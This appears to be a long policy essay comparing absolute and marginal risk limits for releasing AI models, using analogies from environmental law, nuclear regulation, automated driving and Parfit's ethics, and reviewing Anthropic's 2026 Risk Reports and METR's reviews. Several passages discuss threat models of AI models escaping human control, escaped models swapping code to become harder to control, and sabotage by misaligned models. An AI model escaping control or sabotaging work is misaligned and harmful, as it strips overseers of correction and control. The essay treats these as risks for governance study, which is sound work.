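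In *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), the California Court of Appeal struck down the exemption. Under the guidelines, agencies would have compared each project with the combined effect of all the others, so they would have had to do less cumulative analysis as the problem got worse. The court reasoned instead that the worse existing problems are, the less a project has to add before its contribution counts as significant.

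The court also limited this principle by denying that "one [additional] molecule" of pollution is necessarily significant wherever the air is already bad. A serious problem caused by others does not by itself show that a project's contribution is considerable.

The line between one molecule and a considerable contribution is unclear. A former lawyer for the Resources Agency told CP&DR, a publication on Californian planning, that "absolutely nobody knows what 'cumulatively considerable' means." The court declined to save the exemption by reading "de minimis" as a fixed amount of pollution, because that would again mean judging each project in isolation.

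The most practical solution is probably another guideline, which the court upheld. It lets an agency find a contribution insignificant if the project complies with an approved plan for addressing the cumulative problem, such as a regional air quality plan. Opponents can still force a full report by producing substantial evidence that the contribution may be considerable anyway. A good plan limits the total and sets requirements for each project, so nobody has to decide case by case which contributions are small enough.

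The principle that a worse burden makes an addition more serious depends on how damage grows. If $D(b)$ is the damage at burden $b$, an addition of $x$ causes extra damage of

$$D(b + x) - D(b)$$

If damage rises with the square of the burden, increasing the burden from one unit to two adds three units of damage, while increasing it from ten to 11 adds 21. If damage is proportional to the burden, each extra unit adds the same damage regardless of the existing burden. If damage levels off as the burden grows, an extra unit adds less damage when the burden is already high.

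AI misuse can follow the last pattern, because a second model adds little if attackers already get all the help they can use from the first. The Californian principle therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI. But if society has set a limit on the total burden, each addition leaves less room below it. This is a separate reason to be stricter when the burden is high, regardless of how damage increases with the burden.

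### "If we don't mine this coal, others will"

A 2017 Tenth Circuit case concerned four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the life of two mines that together produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of American coal. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The federal Bureau of Land Management, which controls much of the basin, concluded that issuing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it refused. AI developers use the same argument when they cite a rival's model as a reason that their own adds little risk.

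The Tenth Circuit called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and rejected it. The Bureau had produced no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. The assumption also contradicted basic economics, because the Bureau itself expected the replacement coal to cost more, and when coal costs more, power companies burn less of it and switch to other fuels.

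A government energy forecast that the Bureau itself had relied on showed this effect. In the forecast's high-cost scenario, the price of coal in 2030 was 52% higher than in the main scenario, and consumption was 16% lower. At the same ratio, a 10% price rise would reduce consumption by about 3%, or 35 million tons a year. Other mines would then replace 195 million of the 230 million tons, or 85%, but refusing the leases would still prevent about 58 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, minus whatever the replacement fuels emitted.

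So the substitution argument can be mostly right and still lead to the wrong answer, because the part of a large enough activity that nobody replaces can itself be large.

NEPA requires a comparison of the world with and without the leases, and the court faulted the Bureau for assuming the result, not for making the comparison. The court did not insist on computer modelling of the coal market, partly because the environmental groups hadn't asked for it in time. One of the three judges declined to join the majority's remarks on climate science but agreed about the economics. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes the decision as the first by an appeals court to address the theory directly in a case about coal leasing.

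The ruling had a modest practical effect. The court ordered the Bureau to revise its analysis but did not cancel the leases, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The Bureau could also have approved the leases again after admitting that they would raise emissions. Since *Seven County*, an agency in its position might try to avoid the question by arguing that power plants are separate projects. But if it relied on perfect substitution, a court could still find that assumption irrational.

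### A ceiling and an increment for clean air

NEPA only requires agencies to study harm, whereas the Clean Air Act limits it. In areas where the air already meets national standards, the act applies an absolute and a marginal criterion together. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains both. The absolute criterion is the national standard, a ceiling on the total concentration of a pollutant from all sources. The marginal criterion is the increment, the most that the concentration may rise above a baseline. The baseline is generally the concentration at the time of the first complete application for a major permit affecting the area.

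If $C_0$ is the baseline, $I$ the increment and $L$ the ceiling, the concentration $C$ must satisfy

$$C \le \min(C_0 + I,\ L)$$

The ceiling for nitrogen dioxide, which comes mainly from burning fuel, is a yearly average of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. The increment is 2.5 in the most protected areas, such as large national parks, 50 in areas set aside for more industrial growth, and 25 in most others. The table uses the increment of 25.

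| Baseline | Baseline plus increment | Highest permitted concentration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| 60 | 85 | 85 | 25 |
| 90 | 115 | 100 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the increment keeps pollution below the ceiling. In the third, pollution would reach the ceiling before the increment is used up.

All new sources in an area share one increment. If the baseline is 30 and companies propose ten plants that would each add five micrograms at the same place, the first five use up the increment. The sixth can go ahead only if pollution from another source falls. If the baseline rose with each approval, all ten would pass and the concentration would reach 80, still under the ceiling. The increment thus preserves clean air, as some NRC staff had wanted to preserve the extra safety of new reactors.

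Each major new source must also install the best available control technology, even if plenty of the increment remains. Otherwise the first applicant could waste the increment on pollution that was easy to prevent.

The weak point is the baseline date. Stensvaag (2005), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, calls the way these dates arise random and chaotic. Suppose two similar valleys start at 30 micrograms, and small sources gradually raise the concentration. If the first valley gets a major application immediately, its limit is 55. If the second gets none until the concentration has reached 45, its limit is 70. The second valley may end up with dirtier air only because nobody applied sooner. A separate fixed date for construction at large sources reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

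These rules don't apply to a pollutant that already exceeds its ceiling in an area. Regulators there can require a new source to offset its emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. When the Hanford plant applied for its permits, for example, local rules required offsets from sources that emitted more than 250 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day. Offsets avoid the deadlock that a limit on total risk can create, because a new source can still open if it doesn't raise the total. The equivalent for AI would be to require a developer to reduce the risk from existing systems by at least as much as its new model adds. This would be much harder to verify, since nobody can measure the risk from an AI model as directly as the emissions from a chimney.

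### Exempting small sources

To show that a new plant won't break either limit, its owner may have to model pollution from every important source in the area. That is a lot of work for a plant that adds almost nothing. EPA therefore uses "significant impact levels". When EPA (2007) proposed these levels for fine particles (PM2.5), it described them as thresholds for insignificant contributions.

The 2010 version, which *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs* reproduces, made the exemption automatic. In the most protected areas, a source that would add less than 0.06 micrograms per cubic metre to the yearly average counted as having shown that it would not contribute to a violation. The increment in those areas is one microgram per cubic metre, according to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection. Seventeen sources just under the threshold could use up the whole increment without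 any having to calculate the total.

Even one new plant could cause a violation. If earlier plants had used 0.98 of the one microgram allowed, a new plant adding 0.05 would take the area over the limit but still qualify for the exemption. The environmental group Sierra Club challenged the rule, and EPA conceded that permitting authorities needed discretion to require a full analysis in such cases. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the automatic exemption in January 2013.

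In 2018, EPA issued guidance that recommends similar thresholds but lets the permitting authority decide in each case whether to rely on them. This resembles the NRC's approach to very small changes at a nuclear plant. Both agencies save effort on small additions, but someone still needs a rough idea of the total to know when the shortcut is unsafe.

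## Cases in which the two criteria disagree

The five cases below use invented numbers. Each concerns one kind of harm over one year and uses the limits from the first worked example, which are 0.5% for an absolute criterion and an increase of 0.1 percentage points for a marginal one. Limits on attributed risk and on total risk lead to the same result in all five cases, so one column covers both.

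| Case | Total risk before and after | Attributed risk | Added risk (points) | Absolute criterion | Marginal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-copy of a dangerous model | 2.00%, then 2.05% | 0.85% | 0.05 | fails | passes |
| 2. First model with a new dangerous ability | 0.02%, then 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.30 | passes | fails |
| 3. Safer replacement for human drivers | 4%, then 2% | 2% | −2 | fails | passes |
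| 4. Second model that could escape control | 1%, then 1.99% | 1% | 0.99 | fails | fails |
| 5. Second developer to drop its safeguards | 2%, then 2% | 1% | 0 | fails | passes |

The criteria agree in case 4, but a developer that compares its model with a rival's can easily think they don't.

### A near-copy of a dangerous model

Anyone can download an open-weight model that creates a 2% yearly chance of an attack. A company wants to offer a near-copy as an online service. The service's attributed risk would be 0.85% a year, of which 0.80% comes from the two-fifths of attackers who would switch from the older model and 0.05% from people who had never heard of that model.

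The marginal verdict is sound here. Blocking the near-copy would prevent only 0.05 points of risk, because the other attackers can still download the older model. If the company added safeguards that stopped 41% of the attackers using its model, its attributed risk would fall to the 0.5% limit, but total risk would fall by only about 0.02 points.

Counting shares of a result can lead to bad decisions, as Derek Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can save them all. You could join as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each of the five rescuers gets credit for a fifth of the hundred lives, joining counts as saving twenty people and looks better than saving ten. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so joining them would save no one extra and the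 ten would die. A company would make a similar mistake if it spent its whole safety budget on cutting risk from 0.85% to 0.5% when the same money could pay for defences that work against both models.

The near-copy passes only because attackers know about the older model and can easily switch to it. GovAI's researchers doubt that this is always true. The comparison also depends on nobody being able to withdraw the older model. OpenAI could rely on this when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but a company can't if the only comparable model is closed, because that model's developer could withdraw it.

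### The first model with a new dangerous ability

Now suppose no such model exists, and the yearly risk of the attack is 0.02%. A developer builds the first model that can help novices carry it out, which would raise the risk to 0.32%. That is within the 0.5% limit, but the attack would be sixteen times as likely as before.

If people have seriously considered the 0.5% limit and accepted it, there is a good argument for allowing the release. The marginal criterion also oddly rules out the first developer's model but would allow an equally dangerous copy a month later, so every developer has a reason to let somebody else go first. If one developer ignores the rule, the others can follow without breaking it.

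The argument for refusal is that 0.32% is a guess about an ability nobody has seen in use. If the true increase is three times the estimate, total risk is 0.92%, well over the 0.5% limit. Even if the estimate is right, this one model would use up 0.30 of the 0.48 percentage points left for all developers. The US nuclear regulator would not normally consider a single increase larger than a tenth of its limit on total risk, which here would be 0.05 percentage points.

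The refusal is more convincing if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it could not undo the release if the risk estimate proved too low. For a closed model, the absolute verdict is reasonable if the benefits are large and the developer starts with a small group of users and can withdraw the model quickly. Under either verdict, this release deserves much more scrutiny than the copies that follow, because it is the one that changes the total risk.

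### A safer replacement that is still over the limit

With human drivers, a taxi company has a 4% chance of a fatal crash each year. An automated system would cut that to 2%, which is still four times the absolute criterion's limit of 0.5%.

The marginal verdict is again sound here, provided that the new system replaces the drivers, because refusing it would keep the 4% risk in place. But if the company kept all its human-driven taxis and added an automated fleet of the same size, the chance of at least one fatal crash would be 5.92%. The added risk would be 1.92 points, and the fleet would fail both criteria.

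People who work on automated driving have debated the choice between absolute and marginal criteria for years. One phrase they use is "positive risk balance", which means that automated vehicles lower the risk of taking part in traffic compared with an average human driver. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission, was an early and influential source for the idea. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the report's main finding as an ethical imperative to use automated driving if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do.

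The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from engineering standards and sounds like an absolute criterion. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) examine an industry white paper that uses both this phrase and "positive risk balance". The white paper defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen think its definitions give developers too much say over what is acceptable, and that it should explain how a positive risk balance relates to its definition of safety.

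In law, a risk limit that appears absolute can actually be a comparison. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) found that under UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This standard assumes a better driver than the average one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers.

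Whether an automated fleet is acceptable can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal crash is 2% for the automated fleet, 4% for the company's current drivers, and 1.5% for careful drivers in the same taxis. The fleet has a positive risk balance compared with the current drivers, but its risk is unreasonable under the UN and EU definition, which uses careful drivers as the comparison. This stricter comparison makes sense if the company could hire careful drivers instead, since automation would then raise the risk from 1.5% to 2%. If it can't, rejecting automation leaves the risk at 4%.

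German rules are harder to apply. According to Nolte and colleagues, one provision forbids automated vehicles from endangering life and limb at all, which would rule out every vehicle if read literally. Another allows the risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. In a hypothetical city, human-driven cars kill 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrians would be 50% more likely to die. Koopman, who originated the autonomous vehicle safety standard UL 4600, told Autonomous Vehicle International that "safer than human driver" is too simple a test by itself. He would also consider this kind of risk transfer, along with negligent driving, fairness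 and unreasonable risks that an average conceals.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses both kinds of evidence. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the company describe twelve criteria for approving a new version of its driving system. One compares the predicted collision rate per million miles with a human benchmark. Another compares the system's reactions in dangerous situations with those of a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human. Others concern behaviour in particular situations, such as obeying traffic rules. A system that crashed half as often as human drivers could still fail if it regularly drove past stopped school buses.

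Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call the choice between overall statistics and behaviour in single events a "false choice". They are probably right, but their paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how much risk the company accepts. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of harm into one figure. If Waymo can't do this with millions of miles of driving data, developers of general-purpose models will find it even harder.

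A draft global regulation from January 2026 also required automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). That June, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with the same two requirements (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). If "unreasonable" still means "worse than a careful driver", the requirements largely repeat each other. They are separate tests only if regulators also use the first one to reject particular dangers, such as the extra pedestrian deaths, in a vehicle that is safer overall.

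### Two models that could each escape control

In the earlier example, two models each have an independent 1% yearly chance of escaping human control. If a rival already runs the first, a developer that runs the second would raise the yearly chance of at least one escape by 0.99 percentage points, nearly ten times the permitted increase.

Both criteria correctly rule out a model that could escape by itself. The developer could claim that its model is no more dangerous than a rival's. But its model could escape whether or not the rival's had, so the rival's recklessness doesn't excuse the developer.

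A better defence is that the risks may not be independent, because one flaw could cause both models to escape. If such a flaw accounted for half of each model's risk, the second model would add about 0.5 points, still five times the marginal limit. The second model would pass the marginal test only if the shared flaw accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the risk.

Interaction between escaped models could also push the total above 1.99%. Williams and colleagues suggest that these models might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies to create hybrids that are harder to control. This is speculative, but it means independence isn't necessarily the worst case.

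Tiny independent risks can add up to a large one. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each of a reactor's thousand components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. The reactor would have about a 31% chance of a catastrophe in a year, although the engineers had ignored the risk from every component.

### Safeguards that work only together

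Developers A and B have equally capable models, and attackers move to whichever one will help them. The yearly risk of an attack depends on both developers:

| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | 0.2% | 2% |
| **A drops its safeguards** | 2% | 2% |

If both developers start with safeguards and A drops its own, A adds 1.8 points of risk and fails the marginal test. If A drops them anyway, B can then drop its safeguards without adding risk, so B passes. Once B does, A passes too, because restoring A's safeguards alone would change nothing. Each developer can now show that it adds no risk, although together they have added 1.8 points.

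The attack risk here is overdetermined, which means it has more than enough causes, so removing any one of them makes no difference. A simple legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither would have done anything wrong.

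Parfit finds that conclusion absurd. He argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but X and Y would have been enough, so Astaire isn't in the group. In the AI case, the smallest group is A and B.

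A limit on attributed risk supports the absolute criterion's verdict. If the attackers split equally between the unguarded models, each model has an attributed risk of 1% and fails. Each developer can meet the limit by restoring its own safeguards, and if both do so, the yearly risk falls to 0.2%.

For one developer at a time, the arithmetic is almost the same as for the near-copy, but the older model there was beyond anyone's control, while A and B can both still change what they do. Another of Parfit's examples helps show when a developer that moves second shares the responsibility. X has given a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in the only way possible, which kills the poisoned man immediately. Parfit holds X alone responsible, because Y would not have acted if X hadn't poisoned the man. If Y had simply wanted to kill him, X and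 Y would share the responsibility. By this reasoning, a developer that would have released its dangerous model anyway can't put all the blame on a rival that released one first.

The redundancy doesn't have to be complete for this problem to arise. In the example from the replies to Krueger's post, a single developer would create a 72% risk of doom, but the third developer raises the risk only from 86.4% to 89.28%. Any of the three could call itself the third and claim responsibility for only 2.88 points. These shares would add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk the three create together. A sixth developer would add about 0.02 points, so it would easily pass the marginal test even though the total risk would be about 90%.

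### What one developer can answer for

B could reply that a decision-maker is responsible only for what it can change. B can't restore A's safeguards, and keeping its own would cost money and annoy honest users without preventing an attack. Requiring B to keep them anyway looks more like a way to keep B blameless than a way to improve safety.

Parfit moved towards this view in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he withdrew his argument about sets of acts and concluded that the effects of single acts are enough to explain what each person should do. But one has to judge those acts by what the person had reason to believe at the time. If X and Y didn't know about each other, each expected to kill a man who would otherwise have lived, and that is enough to make each shot wrong.

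The same change makes the marginal criterion stricter for B. Let $q$ be the probability that A is using its safeguards or soon will be. By going without its own, B adds an expected

$$1.8 \times q$$

percentage points of risk. This is more than the permitted 0.1 points whenever $q$ is above about 5.6%. B therefore passes only if it is almost certain that A will stay unguarded. Parfit calls a situation like this a "Flat Valley". Nobody can climb out alone, but trying does no harm and will succeed if the others try too.

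Safeguards require some sacrifice, however, and if B restores them alone, its sacrifice achieves nothing. Parfit acknowledges that even a small sacrifice turns the Flat Valley into a coordination problem, in which each side wants to know what the other will do. If A and B each promise to restore their safeguards after the other does, they may wait forever. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a better agreement, in which each person promises to act on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. Once both developers have promised, both must act, though each would still need a way to check that the other had acted.

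B can also try to persuade A. If it has a realistic chance of succeeding, it can't treat A's behaviour as fixed. A regulator with authority over both developers has even less reason to treat either developer's behaviour as fixed, because its decision covers both sets of safeguards and the added risk is 1.8 points. The marginal criterion then gives the right answer, since the baseline no longer includes the other developer's bad decision.

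Other philosophers think the reasons for acting matter. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original argument and suggests that people's intentions determine whether such acts are wrong. Their intentions might distinguish a developer that reluctantly drops a useless safeguard from one that welcomes the excuse to drop it. That difference matters for blame, but it is a poor basis for a release rule, because a regulator can seldom verify a company's motives and the risk is 2% either way.

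### Which criterion fits

The five verdicts depend mainly on four features, which can support different verdicts in the same case. An open-weight model that is nearly a copy of an existing open-weight model adds little risk today because attackers could use the existing one instead, but nobody could withdraw the new model if that judgement proved wrong. When the features conflict, irreversibility should probably matter most, because a developer can correct other mistakes later.

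| Feature | A marginal criterion fits better when | An absolute criterion fits better when |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | attackers would use another system instead, or the new system replaces a riskier one | the new system brings in new users, or the harm doesn't depend on which system an attacker chooses |
| Independence of sources | the sources are independent, because added risk is then close to attributed risk | several sources would each be enough to cause the harm, and their owners can still change them |
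| Reversibility | nobody can withdraw the older system, but the developer can withdraw the new one | nobody can withdraw the new system, which also needs a wide safety margin and a check on added risk |
| Ability to coordinate | the developer has almost no chance of changing what others do, or one regulator decides for all of them | developers decide separately but could agree on safeguards, or would each follow if the others did |

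## Criteria that combine a limit and a comparison

A developer or regulator can require a release to pass both an absolute and a marginal criterion, as US regulators do for changes to nuclear plants and for new sources of air pollution. Nobody appears to have set numerical limits for both in AI yet. Anthropic has come closest, with a policy of reporting both kinds of risk, but the policy sets no numerical limit on either.

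### Anthropic's rules for reporting both risks

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each threat, the company has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small because rivals' models are already dangerous.

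Anthropic may still go ahead in that situation, but it has to do more work first. If it decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies continuing partly by a marginal argument, the report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
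- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board. If a marginal argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission.

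These rules make a marginal argument harder to use quietly, which is an improvement on the old competitor clause in a footnote. But they contain no limit, so the board and the Trust could approve a release at any level of risk. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the rules apply. If it rates the absolute risk as low, it needs no marginal argument and avoids both the extra analysis and the special approval. It therefore has an incentive to argue that the absolute risk is low, much as it had an incentive under the old policy to argue that the added risk was small.

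Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for every model above a certain capability level. This would take little effort, and the company couldn't avoid it by choosing a different argument. They also doubt that honest reporting will have the same effect as a pause. Governments may notice when a company stops work, but they probably won't react the same way when it reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model.

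### The reports of February and August 2026

In its February report, Anthropic defines absolute risk as the total risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. This differs from both attributed risk and the actual total. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 0.1% yearly risk and there are ten developers, including Anthropic, with independent risks. The absolute risk is then about 1% a year. If the other nine are less careful and carry 0.3% each, the actual total is about 2.8%.

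The definition has two advantages. Anthropic can't use a rival's recklessness to excuse its own risk, and it can make the estimate without knowing anything about its rivals. But nobody could use the result to check whether total risk stays under a ceiling.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the August report in detail. The August report covers models in use on 15 July, and the table compares its ratings with February's.

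| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned models | very low but not negligible | low |
| Automated research and development | very low | low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible for known weapons; low but with substantial uncertainty for novel ones | low but not negligible |

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also raised its biological risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer measure capability gains.

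Anthropic probably didn't need a marginal argument in either report, in which case the special approval procedure remains untested. In the February summary, it reasoned that the risks were low and that continuing would let it do beneficial things. By August the ratings had risen only to "low", and Anthropic again concluded that the benefits justified its work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the reporting of both absolute and marginal risk but points out that "low" has no strict definition. He is inclined to rate the misalignment risk as medium. He also finds an overall rating of "very low" hard to defend, because Anthropic rates one component, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one component. Ratings in words make this kind of mistake easy, and they can't be used to add up the risk from ten companies.

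METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of both reports. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating on automated research, partly because of weaknesses in the overall argument. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated review.

The August report received a more favorable review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

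This disagreement matters because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted report, and its promises to delay development can take effect. A company that misjudges whether a model crosses the threshold can therefore apply the wrong rules, even if it is right that the risk is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less information, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026, but according to Mowshowitz it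 hadn't done so for the August report.

### Ten releases under three rules

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to put a ceiling on total risk and a limit on what each release may add. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5% a year and the permitted increase $\delta$ is 0.3 percentage points, larger than in earlier examples. Total risk starts at 0.5% a year, and ten developers each want to release a model that would add 0.2 points. If one model fails either test, the next developer can still apply.

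With only the marginal criterion, all ten models pass. Total risk after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = 0.5 + 0.2n$$

so it ends at 2.5%, five times its starting level. With only the ceiling, the first five models pass and bring the total to exactly 1.5%. The sixth would take it to 1.7%, so it fails, and so do the other four. Combining the two rules gives the same result as the ceiling alone, because no release is large enough to fail the marginal test.

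Now suppose the third model would add 0.4 points instead of 0.2.

| Rule | All ten add 0.2 points | The third adds 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Increase of at most 0.3 points | all ten pass; total 2.5% | all but the third pass; total 2.3% |
| Ceiling of 1.5% | the first five pass; total 1.5% | the first four pass; total 1.5% |
| Both | the first five pass; total 1.5% | the first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth pass; total 1.5% |

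If every estimate is right, the combined rule doesn't reduce total risk any further than the ceiling alone would. It only leaves room for more of the smaller releases. The rule helps mainly when an estimate is wrong. Total risk is 0.9% before the third release. If the third model adds three times its estimated 0.4 points, the total rises to 2.1%. The same error in a model estimated to add 0.2 points would bring the total to 1.5%, which is the ceiling. When each release adds less risk, people have a better chance of noticing an error before it takes the total over the ceiling.

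The third developer could improve its safeguards until the model added only 0.3 points. It could also split the release into two steps of 0.2 points each. Splitting would get around the limit on each increase, but both steps would still count towards the ceiling.

The ceiling also causes problems, because the first five developers use up all the risk it allows, leaving none for the sixth, even if its model is the most useful of the ten. Every developer would therefore have a reason to release early. A regulator could reduce the rush by reserving a share of the allowed risk for each developer, or by letting later developers release if they reduce an existing risk by as much as they add.

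A developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction could also use up the remaining risk that the limit allows. If a foreign company published an open-weight model that added 0.6 percentage points after the second release, total risk would reach 1.5% and the remaining eight applicants would have to stop, although none of them caused the increase. The regulator should at least exempt models that lower total risk, as the NRC does for changes that make a plant safer.

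### Frozen baselines and running totals

A regulator could set the same 1.5% ceiling by freezing the baseline at 0.5% and allowing an increase of one percentage point. It is harder to decide what to do as the baseline ages. For example, Anthropic assesses novel weapons risk by comparing models with the best AI of 2023, but it has set no date for reconsidering that baseline.

Scheduled reviews, perhaps every two years, would let a regulator correct the baseline for changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. They would also make it harder to change a rule just because a model is about to break it. Anthropic updated its policy four times in the five months after its February 2026 rewrite, and three of those updates revised or clarified a capability threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.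 Mowshowitz accepts that a developer must sometimes loosen its rules, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

If each review reset the baseline to the current level of risk, the one-point allowance would start again every time. Total risk could then rise from 0.5% to 1.5% before the first review, to 2.5% after it, and to 3.5% after the second. Reviewers should have to justify any higher ceiling separately, by its benefits, rather than derive it from the new baseline.

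Another way to enforce a ceiling is to keep a running total of accepted increases. This avoids estimating the total risk from scratch each time, but it is very sensitive to bias in the estimates. If developers estimated every increase at half its true size, all ten models in the example would pass. The recorded total would be 1.5%, but the true total would be 2.5%, the same as without a ceiling.

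Withdrawals can also make a running total wrong. Suppose one model adds 0.2 points and a later copy adds nothing, because attackers already have the first. If the first developer withdraws its model, the attackers move to the copy and total risk stays the same. Subtracting 0.2 points from the running total would therefore overstate how much more risk the limit allows. Someone would have to re-estimate total risk once or twice a year and correct the running total.

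### Safest rivals, expiry dates and notification

A developer could also compare itself with its safest rival instead of its least safe one. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures if they all have strong ones is a limited version of this. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. A binding rule to match the safest developer would make the others follow. Developers with good safeguards might also benefit commercially, because their rivals would have to pay for them too.

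The comparison would have to use models of similar capability, since a weak model can be safe without any safeguards. Anthropic warns that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether its promises about competitors apply. Even the safest rival may be too dangerous, so this rule works better alongside an absolute limit than in place of one.

If a developer relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, an expiry date would make it justify the decision again. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards include a public acknowledgement but no end date. In the earlier case of developers A and B, total risk was 0.2% if both kept their safeguards and 2% if either dropped them. Suppose both have dropped them, with permission for six months. If the permissions end on different days, each developer can justify renewal by pointing out that the other's safeguards are still down. If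 they end on the same day, both sets of safeguards return, and the first developer to drop them again would raise total risk by 1.8 percentage points. A shared expiry date can therefore break a deadlock that neither developer could break alone, though it would not help with open-weight models.

A duty to notify a regulator when total risk passes some level is the mildest option, since it blocks nothing, but the notice can come too late. With a notification level of 1%, the third of the ten releases would trigger the duty by raising the total to 1.1%, and the fifth would raise it to 1.5%. If the industry made forty releases a year, the regulator would have less than three weeks between the two to respond, so it would need either a lower notification level or the power to act very quickly.

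The duty also works only if someone knows the total risk. It would make more sense for each developer to report the risk its own models add and for the regulator to calculate the total.

### Who could measure the total

No single developer can measure total risk, because its competitors hold much of the evidence. A developer can count the accounts it bans for seeking help with pathogens, but it can't see whether those people had already got part of their plan from a rival's model or turned to one after the ban. It also usually can't test the models that rivals run only internally, and those may matter most for loss of control. Finally, it has a financial interest in a low estimate, which would leave more room under the limit for its next release.

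Sharing the evidence would be difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. Protecting such information is reasonable and may even be good for safety, but it means developers can't simply pool their evidence and the public can't check the result.

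The job therefore needs a body that can demand confidential data from every large developer and does not compete with any of them. Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily. A government institute could better estimate the total if it had legal powers to obtain the data, since a developer can refuse a voluntary request. It could test open-weight models without developers' permission.

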